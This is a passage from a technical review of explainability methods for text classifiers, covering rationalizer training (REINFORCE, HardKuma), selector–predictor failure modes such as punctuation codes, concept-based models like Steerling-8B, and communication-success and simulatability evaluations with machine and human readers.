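cost(z) = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the predictor's error on the kept words, and the second counts those words. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it penalises scattered selections. For beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The table applies this setting to Review A, "superb cast great film", where either strong word is enough for the full positive score.

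| Words kept | Number kept | Switches | Penalty, in units of λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "great" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "superb" and "great" | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All four words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All four selections lead to the same prediction, so training favours the one with the lowest penalty, "superb" alone. Selecting "great" alone has a higher penalty only because the word is in the middle of the review. Keeping the whole review has a lower penalty than keeping just the two strong words. A word's absence from a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the word was uninformative.

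### Learning from random masks

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but sampling a mask interrupts them. If a word's probability of being kept rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the sampled mask usually stays the same, so the gradient through the mask is zero. The average loss over all masks does change smoothly, but computing it exactly for a document of n words would require evaluating 2ⁿ masks.

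Lei and colleagues used a score-function estimate, also known as REINFORCE. The derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, so

gradient of the average cost = average of [ cost(z) × gradient of log p(z) ]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few random draws can estimate it. Suppose the selector keeps a single word with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 if it keeps the word and 0.9 if it drops it. The average loss is 0.9 − 0.8p, so the true slope is −0.8. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and a draw that drops it gives 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. These estimates average to the true slope, but half of the draws give the wrong sign. This makes training noisy, so Lei and colleagues suggested adding techniques to reduce the variance.

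*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the same design but replaced these estimates with the Gumbel trick to make training faster and more stable. The trick adds random noise to each word's score and passes the result through a steep, smooth curve. The output is a number close to 0 or 1 that has a gradient. In the trick's basic form, this number is never exactly 0, so a little of every dropped word reaches the predictor.

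### Exact zeros with HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced a distribution called HardKuma that can produce exact zeros and still has usable gradients. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of the distribution. The model then draws the word's mask value z as follows:

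1. Draw a number u at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). This is a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Set z to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and to t otherwise.

With a = b = 0.5, three draws give:

| u | k | t | z |
|---|---|---|---|
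| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the network. For a given u, z changes smoothly with a and b as long as t is between 0 and 1, so ordinary gradients can reach the selector. Outside that range, the gradient of the prediction error through z is zero. The length penalty still provides a gradient there, because the chance of an exact zero has a simple formula:

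P(z = 0) = 1 − (1 − (0.1/1.2)^a)^b

For a = b = 0.5, the chance of an exact 0 is 15.7%, the chance of an exact 1 is 20.6%, and the remaining 63.7% of draws fall in between. Adding up 1 − P(z = 0) over all the words gives the expected number of kept words, which training can penalise directly instead of counting words in random masks. Bastings and colleagues also let the designer set a target, such as 13% of the text, and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training to reach it. Under the same technique, the Bernoulli version became unstable and sometimes selected every word.

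HardKuma has the drawback that it can keep a word partially. A z of 0.575 multiplies the word's vector by 0.575, so the predictor receives a weakened version of the word. When the trained model makes a prediction, it uses whichever of 0, 1 or something in between is most likely for each word. The predictor may therefore have received only a weakened version of a highlighted word.

Both papers tested their models on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. All the methods selected about 13% of the text for look and 7% for smell and palate.

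| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Words with the most attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Bernoulli, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Bernoulli, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They are generous because any word in the right sentence counts, even "the". They also depend on preparing the data carefully. The ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the rating for smell from remarks about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

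### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Researchers call these explanations faithful by construction because the predictor has no access to the dropped words. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the term "certification of exclusion" for the guarantee that an unselected word contributes nothing to the prediction. Sparse attention offers this guarantee only when the network keeps the words separate, whereas a rationalizer's predictor can mix words freely because the mask has already removed the unselected ones.

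But the guarantee covers only the predictor, and the selector reads the whole text. Suppose the selector keeps a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive" and is nearly always right. The rationale then faithfully shows what the predictor used, but it omits the words, such as "superb" and "great", from which the selector inferred the label. If we deleted those words from the review, the selector might keep a comma instead, and the prediction would change. Running leave-one-out on the whole system, including the selector, could reveal this.

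Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, call this the problem of a dominant selector. The penalties on length and scatter do not prevent it, because a single punctuation mark is already the shortest possible non-empty rationale.

### How the two networks can lock into a poor solution

Joint training can also fail without a hidden code. The selector's choices are nearly random at first. The predictor adapts to them, and the selector then learns from this adapted predictor. The table illustrates this with invented accuracies.

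| | Predictor has learned to use opinion words | Predictor has learned to use incidental words |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps opinion words | 95% | 50% |
| Selector keeps incidental words | 50% | 70% |

If training reaches the 70% solution, neither network can improve by changing alone. The selector would have to switch to opinion words before the predictor could use them, and accuracy would fall to 50% in the meantime.

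Brinner and Zarrieß describe several earlier remedies. One adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words, and trains the selector to make this network fail. On Review A, that would push the selector to keep "great" as well as "superb". Another has the selector and predictor share most of their parameters, so that they respond to similar features. Stronger penalties are unreliable because they can lead the selector to keep every word or none.

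### Spurious correlations in clean data

A spurious correlation links a label to a feature that has nothing to do with the label's meaning. Liu and colleagues found that a selector can create such correlations even when the dataset, where researchers usually look for them, has none.

Suppose 1,000 reviews all contain a full stop, and 500 of them are positive. In the full texts, the full stop is unrelated to the label. But if the selector keeps it in 400 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, 80% of the rationales with a full stop come from positive reviews. The predictor learns from the rationales, so it treats the full stop as evidence of a positive review. This rewards the selector for keeping it in positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. Liu and colleagues show a rationale from a trained model that consists of a single full stop, although they describe the example as cherry-picked.

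Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor can learn meaningless patterns from selected words. They trained a selector to keep 10% of the words in beer reviews without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments labelled about 95% of the training examples correctly. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, labelled only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

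The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a predictor trained on full reviews could fail on short fragments, which are unlike its training data, even if they contained some useful words. Stronger evidence for the conclusion is that the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, as we would expect if it had fitted accidental patterns. This result shows that a predictor can fit meaningless selections, but it doesn't measure how often a normally trained selector makes them.

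Their remedy adds a third network, which they call an attacker. It works in two alternating steps:

1. The attacker learns to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review.
2. The predictor learns to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's selection, while it continues to learn the correct labels from the selector's rationales.

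A predictor that relies on real praise should be harder to attack, because many negative reviews contain no praise to select. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an ordinary rationalizer, the attacker usually reversed the label. With the remedy, it did so only about half the time, which is close to chance for two labels.

Some negative reviews do contain praise, so the remedy could teach the predictor to ignore real evidence. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain phrase of praise, and P₂ the share of negative ones. If the selector always picks the phrase in positive reviews and the attacker always picks it in negative ones, the predictor's best probability of "positive" for that phrase is

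1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is 0.875 if P₁ is 0.6 and P₂ is 0.2. It is never below 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor still treats the phrase as praise.

The next table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for how well the selected words matched human rationales, before and after adding the attacker to Lei and colleagues' design.

| Aspect | About 10% of words kept | About 20% | About 30% |
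|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Smell | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| Palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

The scores also rose on three sets of hotel reviews, by between 4.6 and 13.6 points. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments, so a small gain like the 0.9 points for palate could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all twelve comparisons. With about 10% of the words, the improved rationalizer also matched human rationales better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on smell (66.6 against 59.8) and palate (62.0 against 50.4), though not on look (57.8 against 60.2). Llama's rationales could be any length, and its predictions may not have depended on the words it listed.

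### Rationalizers built on pretrained transformers

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that a stronger network can select worse words. They compared BERT with a GRU, a small recurrent network, on beer reviews. With the design of Lei and colleagues, the F1 score for smell fell from 44.9 with a three-layer GRU to 32.0 with BERT. In 48% of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted the right label from a rationale that recovered at most a fifth of the human rationale and was at least 30% punctuation and function words.

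Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to BERT's last layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and by the end the tokens' vectors are so similar that the selector has trouble distinguishing an opinion word from a comma. The vectors were most similar in the final layer of all three kinds of pretrained model the researchers examined.

Their solution splits one twelve-layer BERT model so that the first seven layers select the words and the last five make the prediction. The last two selecting layers drop words in stages, so that irrelevant words mix less with the rest. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which makes it less likely to adapt to a bad rationale. All the models in the table use BERT and keep 10% of the words.

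| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of Lei and colleagues | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Best earlier method | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| Split model, without the full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Split model | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain comes from splitting the model and dropping words in stages. But this may weaken the guarantee that made rationalizers attractive, that dropped words cannot affect the prediction. Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as the selected words, but their selecting layers apply the mask to hidden states. If the predictor receives those states, it also gets information about the dropped words, as in sparse attention. To exclude those words completely, the predictor would need to start again from the original vectors of the selected words.

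### One model that predicts and explains

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the conflict between selector and predictor by letting the classifier read everything. Their model is a single transformer that outputs a prediction and, for each label, a score between 0 and 1 for every word. It learns to classify from complete texts in the usual way. To train the word scores, they make two altered versions of each text:

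kept version = m × word vector + (1 − m) × blank vector

removed version = (1 − m) × word vector + m × blank vector

Here m is the word's score for the correct label. The same model then classifies both the kept and the removed versions of the text. Training adjusts the scores so that the model predicts the correct label from the kept version and gives that label a low probability on the removed version. Because m can take any value between 0 and 1, gradients can be computed without random draws. The model does not learn to classify the altered texts, so training does not encourage a code based on punctuation. Each word's score also influences those of its neighbours, which produces longer highlighted passages.

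They tested the model on film reviews and on 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species. The table gives sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better), both calculated from the probability of the correct label and averaged over 19 rationale lengths.

| Method | Sufficiency, films | Comprehensiveness, films | Sufficiency, abstracts | Comprehensiveness, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
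| Selector and predictor | −0.024 | 0.210 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Shapley values, estimated | −0.029 | 0.827 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Single model | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The selector and predictor have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, probably because their training rewards a rationale that is enough for the prediction, even if it leaves out other evidence. The single model's high comprehensiveness is not very surprising, because its training rewards nearly what that measure tests. On the abstracts, the single model had worse sufficiency than the other two methods.

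This model is embedded in the sense that it produces the prediction and the explanation together, but its classifier doesn't depend on the selected words. The explanations are therefore learned estimates of which words matter to the classifier. They aren't faithful by construction, so they need the same tests as explanations from LIME or gradients.

### Concepts instead of selected words

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs built explanation into Steerling-8B, a much larger model that generates text rather than assigning labels. They trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The team divided the information behind each output into concepts instead of restricting which words the model can read. A concept is a topic or style that people can recognise, such as sports or sarcasm.

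The researchers built a system called Atlas to obtain the concepts. It extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents and labelled the training text with them. In a pilot study, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of a concept. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

Just before the output layer, the model splits its hidden state h into three parts:

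h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the labelled ones, while the unknown concepts are additional directions that the model learns without labels. Because the output layer is linear, the raw score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. For example, a score of 3.0 might consist of 2.3 from known concepts, 0.5 from unknown ones and 0.2 from the remainder. The model can also change its output by strengthening or weakening a concept.

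The sum is exact by definition, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. It explains more when the remainder is small and the concept names are accurate. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly switched off the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. They acknowledge that a concept can carry hidden information. For example, a direction named "sports" might also encode gender.

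They trained models of several sizes, with and without concepts, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. Adding concepts made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on the concepts, and less on the remainder, to produce their output. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

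This approach can show that the concept "praise" raised the score of a token, but unlike a rationalizer, it doesn't show which words were used, because the hidden state behind that concept may depend on every word the model has processed. To find the words that mattered, Steerling-8B uses leave-one-out, replacing each word with a mask token and measuring the change in the output. The model was trained on masked text throughout, so the altered input resembles its training data, unlike the inputs in most erasure experiments. But like other leave-one-out scores, these can still miss redundant words.

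## Which family best lets a reader predict the classifier's decision?

If a few selected words explain a classifier's prediction, someone who sees only those words should be able to guess it. Treviso and Martins compare wrapper, filter and embedded methods on this basis. They treat an explanation as a message and measure how often the reader correctly guesses the classifier's prediction from it.

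### The communication game

The game starts with a classifier that reads a document and predicts a label. An explainer, which has access to the document, the prediction and possibly the classifier's internal quantities, picks some of the document's words and passes them on as a message, without their order. A layperson, which can be a person or another model, sees only the message and guesses the prediction. The guess counts as a success if it matches the classifier's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of documents for which the guess succeeds:

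CSR = (1/N) Σ [C(xₙ) = L(mₙ)]

Here C(xₙ) is the classifier's prediction for document n, L(mₙ) is the layperson's guess from the message mₙ, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ.

In the automatic experiments, the layperson is a linear classifier that treats the message as a bag of words. Treviso and Martins train a new one for each explainer, using that explainer's messages and the predictions of the classifier being explained. They chose a simple model because a more powerful one might predict well even from bad explanations. A linear layperson does well only if the individual words are predictive of the label.

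This choice puts explanations in which words interact at a disadvantage. In Review B, "not bad", the classifier predicts "positive" for both words together and for the empty text, but "negative" for either word alone. No linear model can reproduce that pattern, so an explainer that correctly selects both words may still fail to communicate the prediction.

### Results with a machine as the reader

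The classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs with attention. On SNLI, the explainer picked words from the premise, and the layperson also received the whole hypothesis. The table shows the CSR of four explainers for the same softmax-attention classifier, with a fixed number of words per message.

| Explainer | SST, 5 words | IMDB, 10 words | AG News, 10 words | Yelp, 10 words | SNLI, 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
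| Random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Erasure (wrapper) | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Input × gradient (filter) | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax attention (filter) | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |

Attention ranks first, erasure second and gradients third on every dataset. The methods can differ only slightly on AG News and SNLI, because ten random words are nearly enough to tell world news from business news, and the SNLI hypothesis alone gives a CSR of about 74%. They differ most on Yelp, which has five possible star ratings.

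A linear reader can classify a text more accurately from a good message than from the full text. Given ten words selected by attention, the layperson labelled 89.46% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 88.96% for a linear model given complete reviews. The explainer chose those words using a network that reads them in context, so part of the classification was already done when the layperson received them.

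Gradients can mislead the layperson, as they did with a positive review of a documentary about Mardi Gras beads and the poor conditions in the Chinese factories that make them. The top words by gradient were "hurt horrible a excellent couldn", and the layperson guessed "negative". The top words by attention included "excellent" and "great", and the layperson guessed correctly. The gradient ranking ignores signs, so the message can include words that counted against the prediction. Treviso and Martins also suggest that the words with the largest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative.

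Attention made the opposite mistake on a negative review of a detective series. It selected "excellent", which described the theme song, and the layperson guessed "positive". The gradient message contained both "excellent" and "badly", and the layperson guessed correctly.

### What the scores say about the families

The erasure explainer represents the wrappers poorly because it chooses words by attention and never checks how much the predicted probability falls when they are removed. On average, its messages overlapped with those of softmax attention by 85% on IMDB and 77% on SNLI, while the gradient messages overlapped with attention by 35% and 40%. The similar scores of erasure and attention are therefore weak evidence about wrappers in general. Treviso and Martins did not test LIME, input reduction or plain leave-one-out.

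The two filters differ by almost 7 points on IMDB and more than 10 on Yelp. In this experiment, the quantity used to rank the words mattered more than the method's family.

Embedded methods are harder to rank because each comes with its own classifier. CSR is comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, since some classifiers are easier to predict than others. A rationalizer's predictor, for example, receives only the selected words, so the message contains almost all of its input, leaving out only their order. The next table gives the average message length and CSR of each embedded method.

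| Embedded method | IMDB: words, CSR | Yelp: words, CSR | SNLI: words, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-entmax attention | 28.23, 92.55 | 60.61, 81.38 | 12.96, 77.25 |
| Sparsemax attention | 12.94, 93.24 | 23.86, 83.55 | 8.27, 82.04 |
| Bernoulli rationalizer | 39.40, 91.66 | 9.15, 84.93 | 15.04, 76.81 |
| HardKuma rationalizer | 24.18, 94.72 | 33.18, 87.39 | 6.40, 74.98 |

HardKuma scored 87.39 on Yelp and softmax attention scored 81.00, but this gap does not show that HardKuma picks better words. The messages also vary greatly in length. SNLI premises average only 14 words, so 1.5-entmax and the Bernoulli rationalizer passed on nearly the whole premise.

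Sparse attention allows a fair comparison between an embedded method and a filter, because the same classifier can supply either all the words with non-zero weight or only the top k. Across two kinds of sparse attention and five datasets, the top-k message had the higher CSR six times and the embedded selection twice, with two ties. Most of the differences were under 1.5 points. The largest was on SNLI, where the top four words from 1.5-entmax scored 80.23 and the full selection of about 13 words scored 77.25. Embedded selection removes the need to choose k, but it usually did not improve CSR.

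### Why longer messages can do worse

When Treviso and Martins varied the message length on IMDB and SNLI, CSR first rose with the number of words and then fell. An empty message carries no information about the classifier. A message with every word in the document doesn't show which words the classifier favoured, so the layperson has to classify the document without help.

The pattern was similar in machine translation. There the classifier is a translation model choosing the next German word, and the layperson sees the German words so far plus k words from the English sentence. With no English words, CSR was about 22%. One word chosen by softmax attention raised it to 62.58%, while one chosen by gradient raised it to only 35.21%. With 1.5-entmax attention, CSR peaked at 63.48% with three words and dropped to 62.69% with five.

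CSR therefore favours short explanations, which Treviso and Martins consider an advantage because long ones are more work for the reader. Its drawback is that it does not reward completeness. In Review A, "superb cast great film", the word "superb" is enough to communicate the prediction, and a message that also includes "great" scores no higher.

### Human readers

For the human study, Treviso and Martins drew 200 documents at random from each of IMDB and SNLI. Two annotators per task saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud and guessed the document's label. The SNLI annotators also saw the full hypothesis. The table compares the annotators' CSR with the linear layperson's on the same documents. The last row shows results for an explainer that Treviso and Martins trained together with the layperson.

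| Explainer | IMDB: words | People | Machine | SNLI: words | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5.0 | 89.25 | 94.00 | 4.0 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
| Input × gradient | 5.0 | 73.50 | 84.50 | 4.0 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Softmax attention | 5.0 | 89.25 | 93.00 | 4.0 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Sparsemax, all selected words | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 | 8.0 | 72.25 | 82.00 |
| Bernoulli rationalizer | 39.4 | 79.00 | 93.50 | 15.2 | 74.50 | 76.00 |
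| HardKuma rationalizer | 24.3 | 83.75 | 93.50 | 6.4 | 79.25 | 71.50 |
| Joint explainer | 2.7 | 96.75 | 98.50 | 2.8 | 58.00 | 93.50 |

With 200 documents, a score near 89% has a standard error of about two points, so the small gaps at the top of the IMDB column may be due to chance. Gradients trail by too much for chance to explain. Machine scores also do not reliably predict human scores. On IMDB, the Bernoulli rationalizer scored the same as softmax attention with the machine reader but ten points lower with people, who had to make sense of 39 shuffled words.

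A more basic problem with the human scores is that the annotators guessed the document's label without seeing any examples of the classifier's behaviour. The classifier is right on about 92% of IMDB reviews, so anyone who can tell whether a review is positive will usually match its decision without learning how it works. The reviews it misclassifies are a better test, because a reader can't match its decision on those by judging the sentiment correctly.

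The published figures let us estimate how well readers predicted those mistakes. With two labels, a reader's guess about a misclassified review matches either the classifier or the true label, so

share of mistakes reproduced = ½ + (CSR − reader's accuracy) / (2 × classifier's error rate)

With words selected by softmax attention on the full IMDB test set, the machine reader matched the classifier's decision 93.06% of the time (its CSR) and the correct label 89.46% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 8.21%, so the reader therefore reproduced about 72% of the classifier's mistakes. The same calculation gives 71% for erasure, 64% for gradients and 54% for random words. Blind guessing would give 50%.

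People did worse. If the classifier made mistakes at its usual rate on the 200 reviews, the annotators reproduced only about 56% of them with softmax attention. This estimate is rough, based on about 16 reviews, but it suggests that the words helped people understand the review and helped very little in predicting when the classifier would misclassify it.

### An explainer trained to communicate

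The joint explainer is a separate network that learns to pick words for an existing classifier. Treviso and Martins trained it and the layperson together to minimise

−log p(ŷ | m) + λ ‖h̃ − h‖²

The first term is small when the layperson assigns a high probability to the classifier's prediction ŷ after reading the message m. In the second term, h is the average of the classifier's hidden states and h̃ is the explainer's estimate of h. This term is meant to keep the explainer close to the classifier's processing, but matching an average does not ensure that the selected words are the ones the classifier used.

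Two networks trained this way can easily develop a code. Treviso and Martins therefore barred 127 common words, such as "the", from the messages and limited how often the explainer received the classifier's prediction. By the end of training, it received the prediction with probability β, set to 20%. They also measured the entropy of the words used across all messages, which is low if the explainer repeats a few words. The table gives their results on validation data.

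| Explainer | IMDB: CSR | IMDB: entropy | SNLI: CSR | SNLI: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 94.44 | 9.38 | 78.66 | 9.76 |
| Joint, β = 0 | 93.04 | 6.16 | 80.74 | 9.81 |
| Joint, β = 0.2 | 98.52 | 6.05 | 93.44 | 9.81 |
| Joint, β = 0.5 | 99.68 | 5.63 | 95.81 | 9.45 |
| Joint, β = 1 | 99.92 | 3.72 | 97.49 | 9.01 |

An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally common words. On IMDB, that is about 670 words for softmax attention, 66 for the joint explainer with β = 0.2, and 13 with β = 1. The explainer with β = 1 reached a near-perfect CSR of 99.92 while using this very small vocabulary to describe thousands of reviews.

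The joint explainer's whole advantage on IMDB came from seeing the classifier's prediction. Without it, the explainer did slightly worse than softmax attention. An explainer that knows the prediction is "positive" can look for the plainest praise in the review, whether or not the classifier relied on it. For the bead documentary, the joint explainer's message was "great excellent". People understand this immediately, which probably explains their CSR of 96.75.

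On SNLI, the machine layperson correctly predicted the classifier's decision from 93.50% of the messages, but people did so from only 58.00%, the lowest human score in the study. The annotators were unsure about 65% of these examples. The layperson had apparently learned conventions that people did not understand. The entropy of the messages' vocabulary hardly changed on SNLI, so messages can contain a code even when their vocabulary is varied.

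*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that an explainer would get a CSR of 100% by sending a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative", the same code that a rationalizer can end up using. Treviso and Martins later co-wrote *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which presents a different way to train explainers and acknowledges that optimising directly for a reader's guesses had sometimes produced trivial messages of punctuation or common words.

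### Hiding the explanation during the test

Pruthi and colleagues remove the incentive for such codes by showing explanations only during training. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, in this case a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews. For each training review, the student gets the teacher's prediction and the 10% of tokens that an explanation method ranks highest. It then predicts the teacher's output on new reviews without highlighting, so an explanation helps only if the student learns something from it that applies to other reviews.

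The students learned from the highlighting in two ways. Attention regularisation pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted tokens. Multitask learning trains the student to predict both the label and which tokens are highlighted. The table shows how often the student matched the teacher. The "position code" highlights the first 10% of tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones.

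| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 4,000 reviews | LSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| Position code | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 |
| Input × gradient | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 |

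Attention explanations helped the student models most overall, followed by integrated gradients. They also did well under multitask learning, even with an LSTM student that has no attention layer, so their success doesn't depend only on any advantage they might have under attention regularisation. The position code, which would have a perfect CSR, did not help the BERT students.

The LSTM results are less clear. Random words raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the position code raised it by 6.3, although neither gain was statistically significant. Part of the benefit in the LSTM results may therefore come from having a second training task, regardless of what the explanation contains.

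LIME, the only true wrapper in this comparison, was at a disadvantage because Pruthi and colleagues gave it only two altered copies per token, so a typical IMDB review got several hundred copies instead of the usual 5,000. LIME still had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the methods they tested, so an explanation can apparently do well on those measures and teach a student very little.

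Fernandes and colleagues turned this test into a training method. Their explainer uses a weighted combination of a transformer's attention heads. Training alternates between two steps. First, the student learns to match the classifier's predictions and the highlighted words. Then the explainer adjusts its head weights so that the student predicts the classifier's decisions better on other examples, where it sees no highlighting. The classifier does not change.

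Student models trained on 2,000 IMDB reviews matched the classifier on 84.84% of test reviews when trained without explanations, 83.84% with input × gradient, 84.20% with integrated gradients, 91.47% with attention from the last layer and 92.84% with the trained explainer. The students always used their own attention to imitate the explanations, which probably favoured attention over gradients. Treviso (2023), in *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, likewise concluded that attention-based methods often do best at explaining models that rate translations.

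### People and language models as students

The clear differences between methods disappear when people replace the student. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 trained undergraduates in two ways. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output on new examples, then studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated the guesses. In the other, they guessed how the model would respond to an edited version of an input. The model got half of the examples wrong, so that recognising the true label did not help participants.

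Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the classifier's decisions on film reviews with 62.67% accuracy. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points and Anchors by 1.71, but both margins of error were more than nine points, so the study could have missed a useful effect. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME raised accuracy significantly, by 11.25 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

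Pruthi and colleagues had no more success when they asked 30 crowdworkers to study 40 reviews with highlighted words and then guess the classifier's output on 20 new ones. The crowdworkers guessed correctly 69% of the time after training with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words, and none of the differences were significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier studies had similar negative results.

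Language models cost less than human readers and have given similar results. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, attention did no better on average than a control without explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) made the newest comparison of wrappers and gradient filters in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They showed a language model 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and word scores, then asked it to label 20 new texts. Ten attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, scored almost the same. LIME led each of the others by at most 0.4 percentage points on average, and none of the 45 pairwise differences were significant.

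Poché and colleagues think the readers, four language models, mostly ignored the classifier and solved the task themselves. The IMDB reviews had been selected so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The readers matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of these reviews and agreed with the true labels far more often. Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents this shortcut, but an explanation can then help just by revealing which class is which. That was the best "explanation" in experiments that used concepts instead of words. The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the word scores.

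Single words may also give a reader too little information to predict a decision. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first one. Giving it the most important word for the first answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Giving it the most important sentence raised accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and giving it the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Much of the gain from reasoning had little to do with the particular model, because Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

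## Which family best reflects what the model used?

No family of methods is the most faithful in every test. The ranking changes with the classifier, the task and the way researchers remove words. The communication success rate cannot show which family is most faithful, because the classifier may not have used a word that helps a reader guess its prediction. To test faithfulness, researchers apply several methods to the same trained classifier and check the selected words against its behaviour. The main comparisons cover wrappers and filters but not embedded methods, which come with their own classifiers.

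### Attention, gradients and random words

A good sufficiency score does not show that a method chose well, since other words might have done just as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore built ICE, a test that compares each explanation with random sets of the same number of words. It starts by measuring how much of the prediction the selected words R preserve:

retention = (s(R alone) − s(empty text)) / (s(x) − s(empty text))

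The result is 1 if the selected words support the prediction as well as the full text does, and 0 if they do no better than an empty text.

In the earlier example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the full text scores 0.78, and the two words that attention selects, "gorgeous" and "seductive", score 0.72. An empty text scores 0.50, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The test then draws 50 random pairs of words from the sentence and calculates the retention of each. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" have higher retention than 46 of the 50 pairs, their win rate is 92%. Words chosen at random would have a win rate of about 50%.

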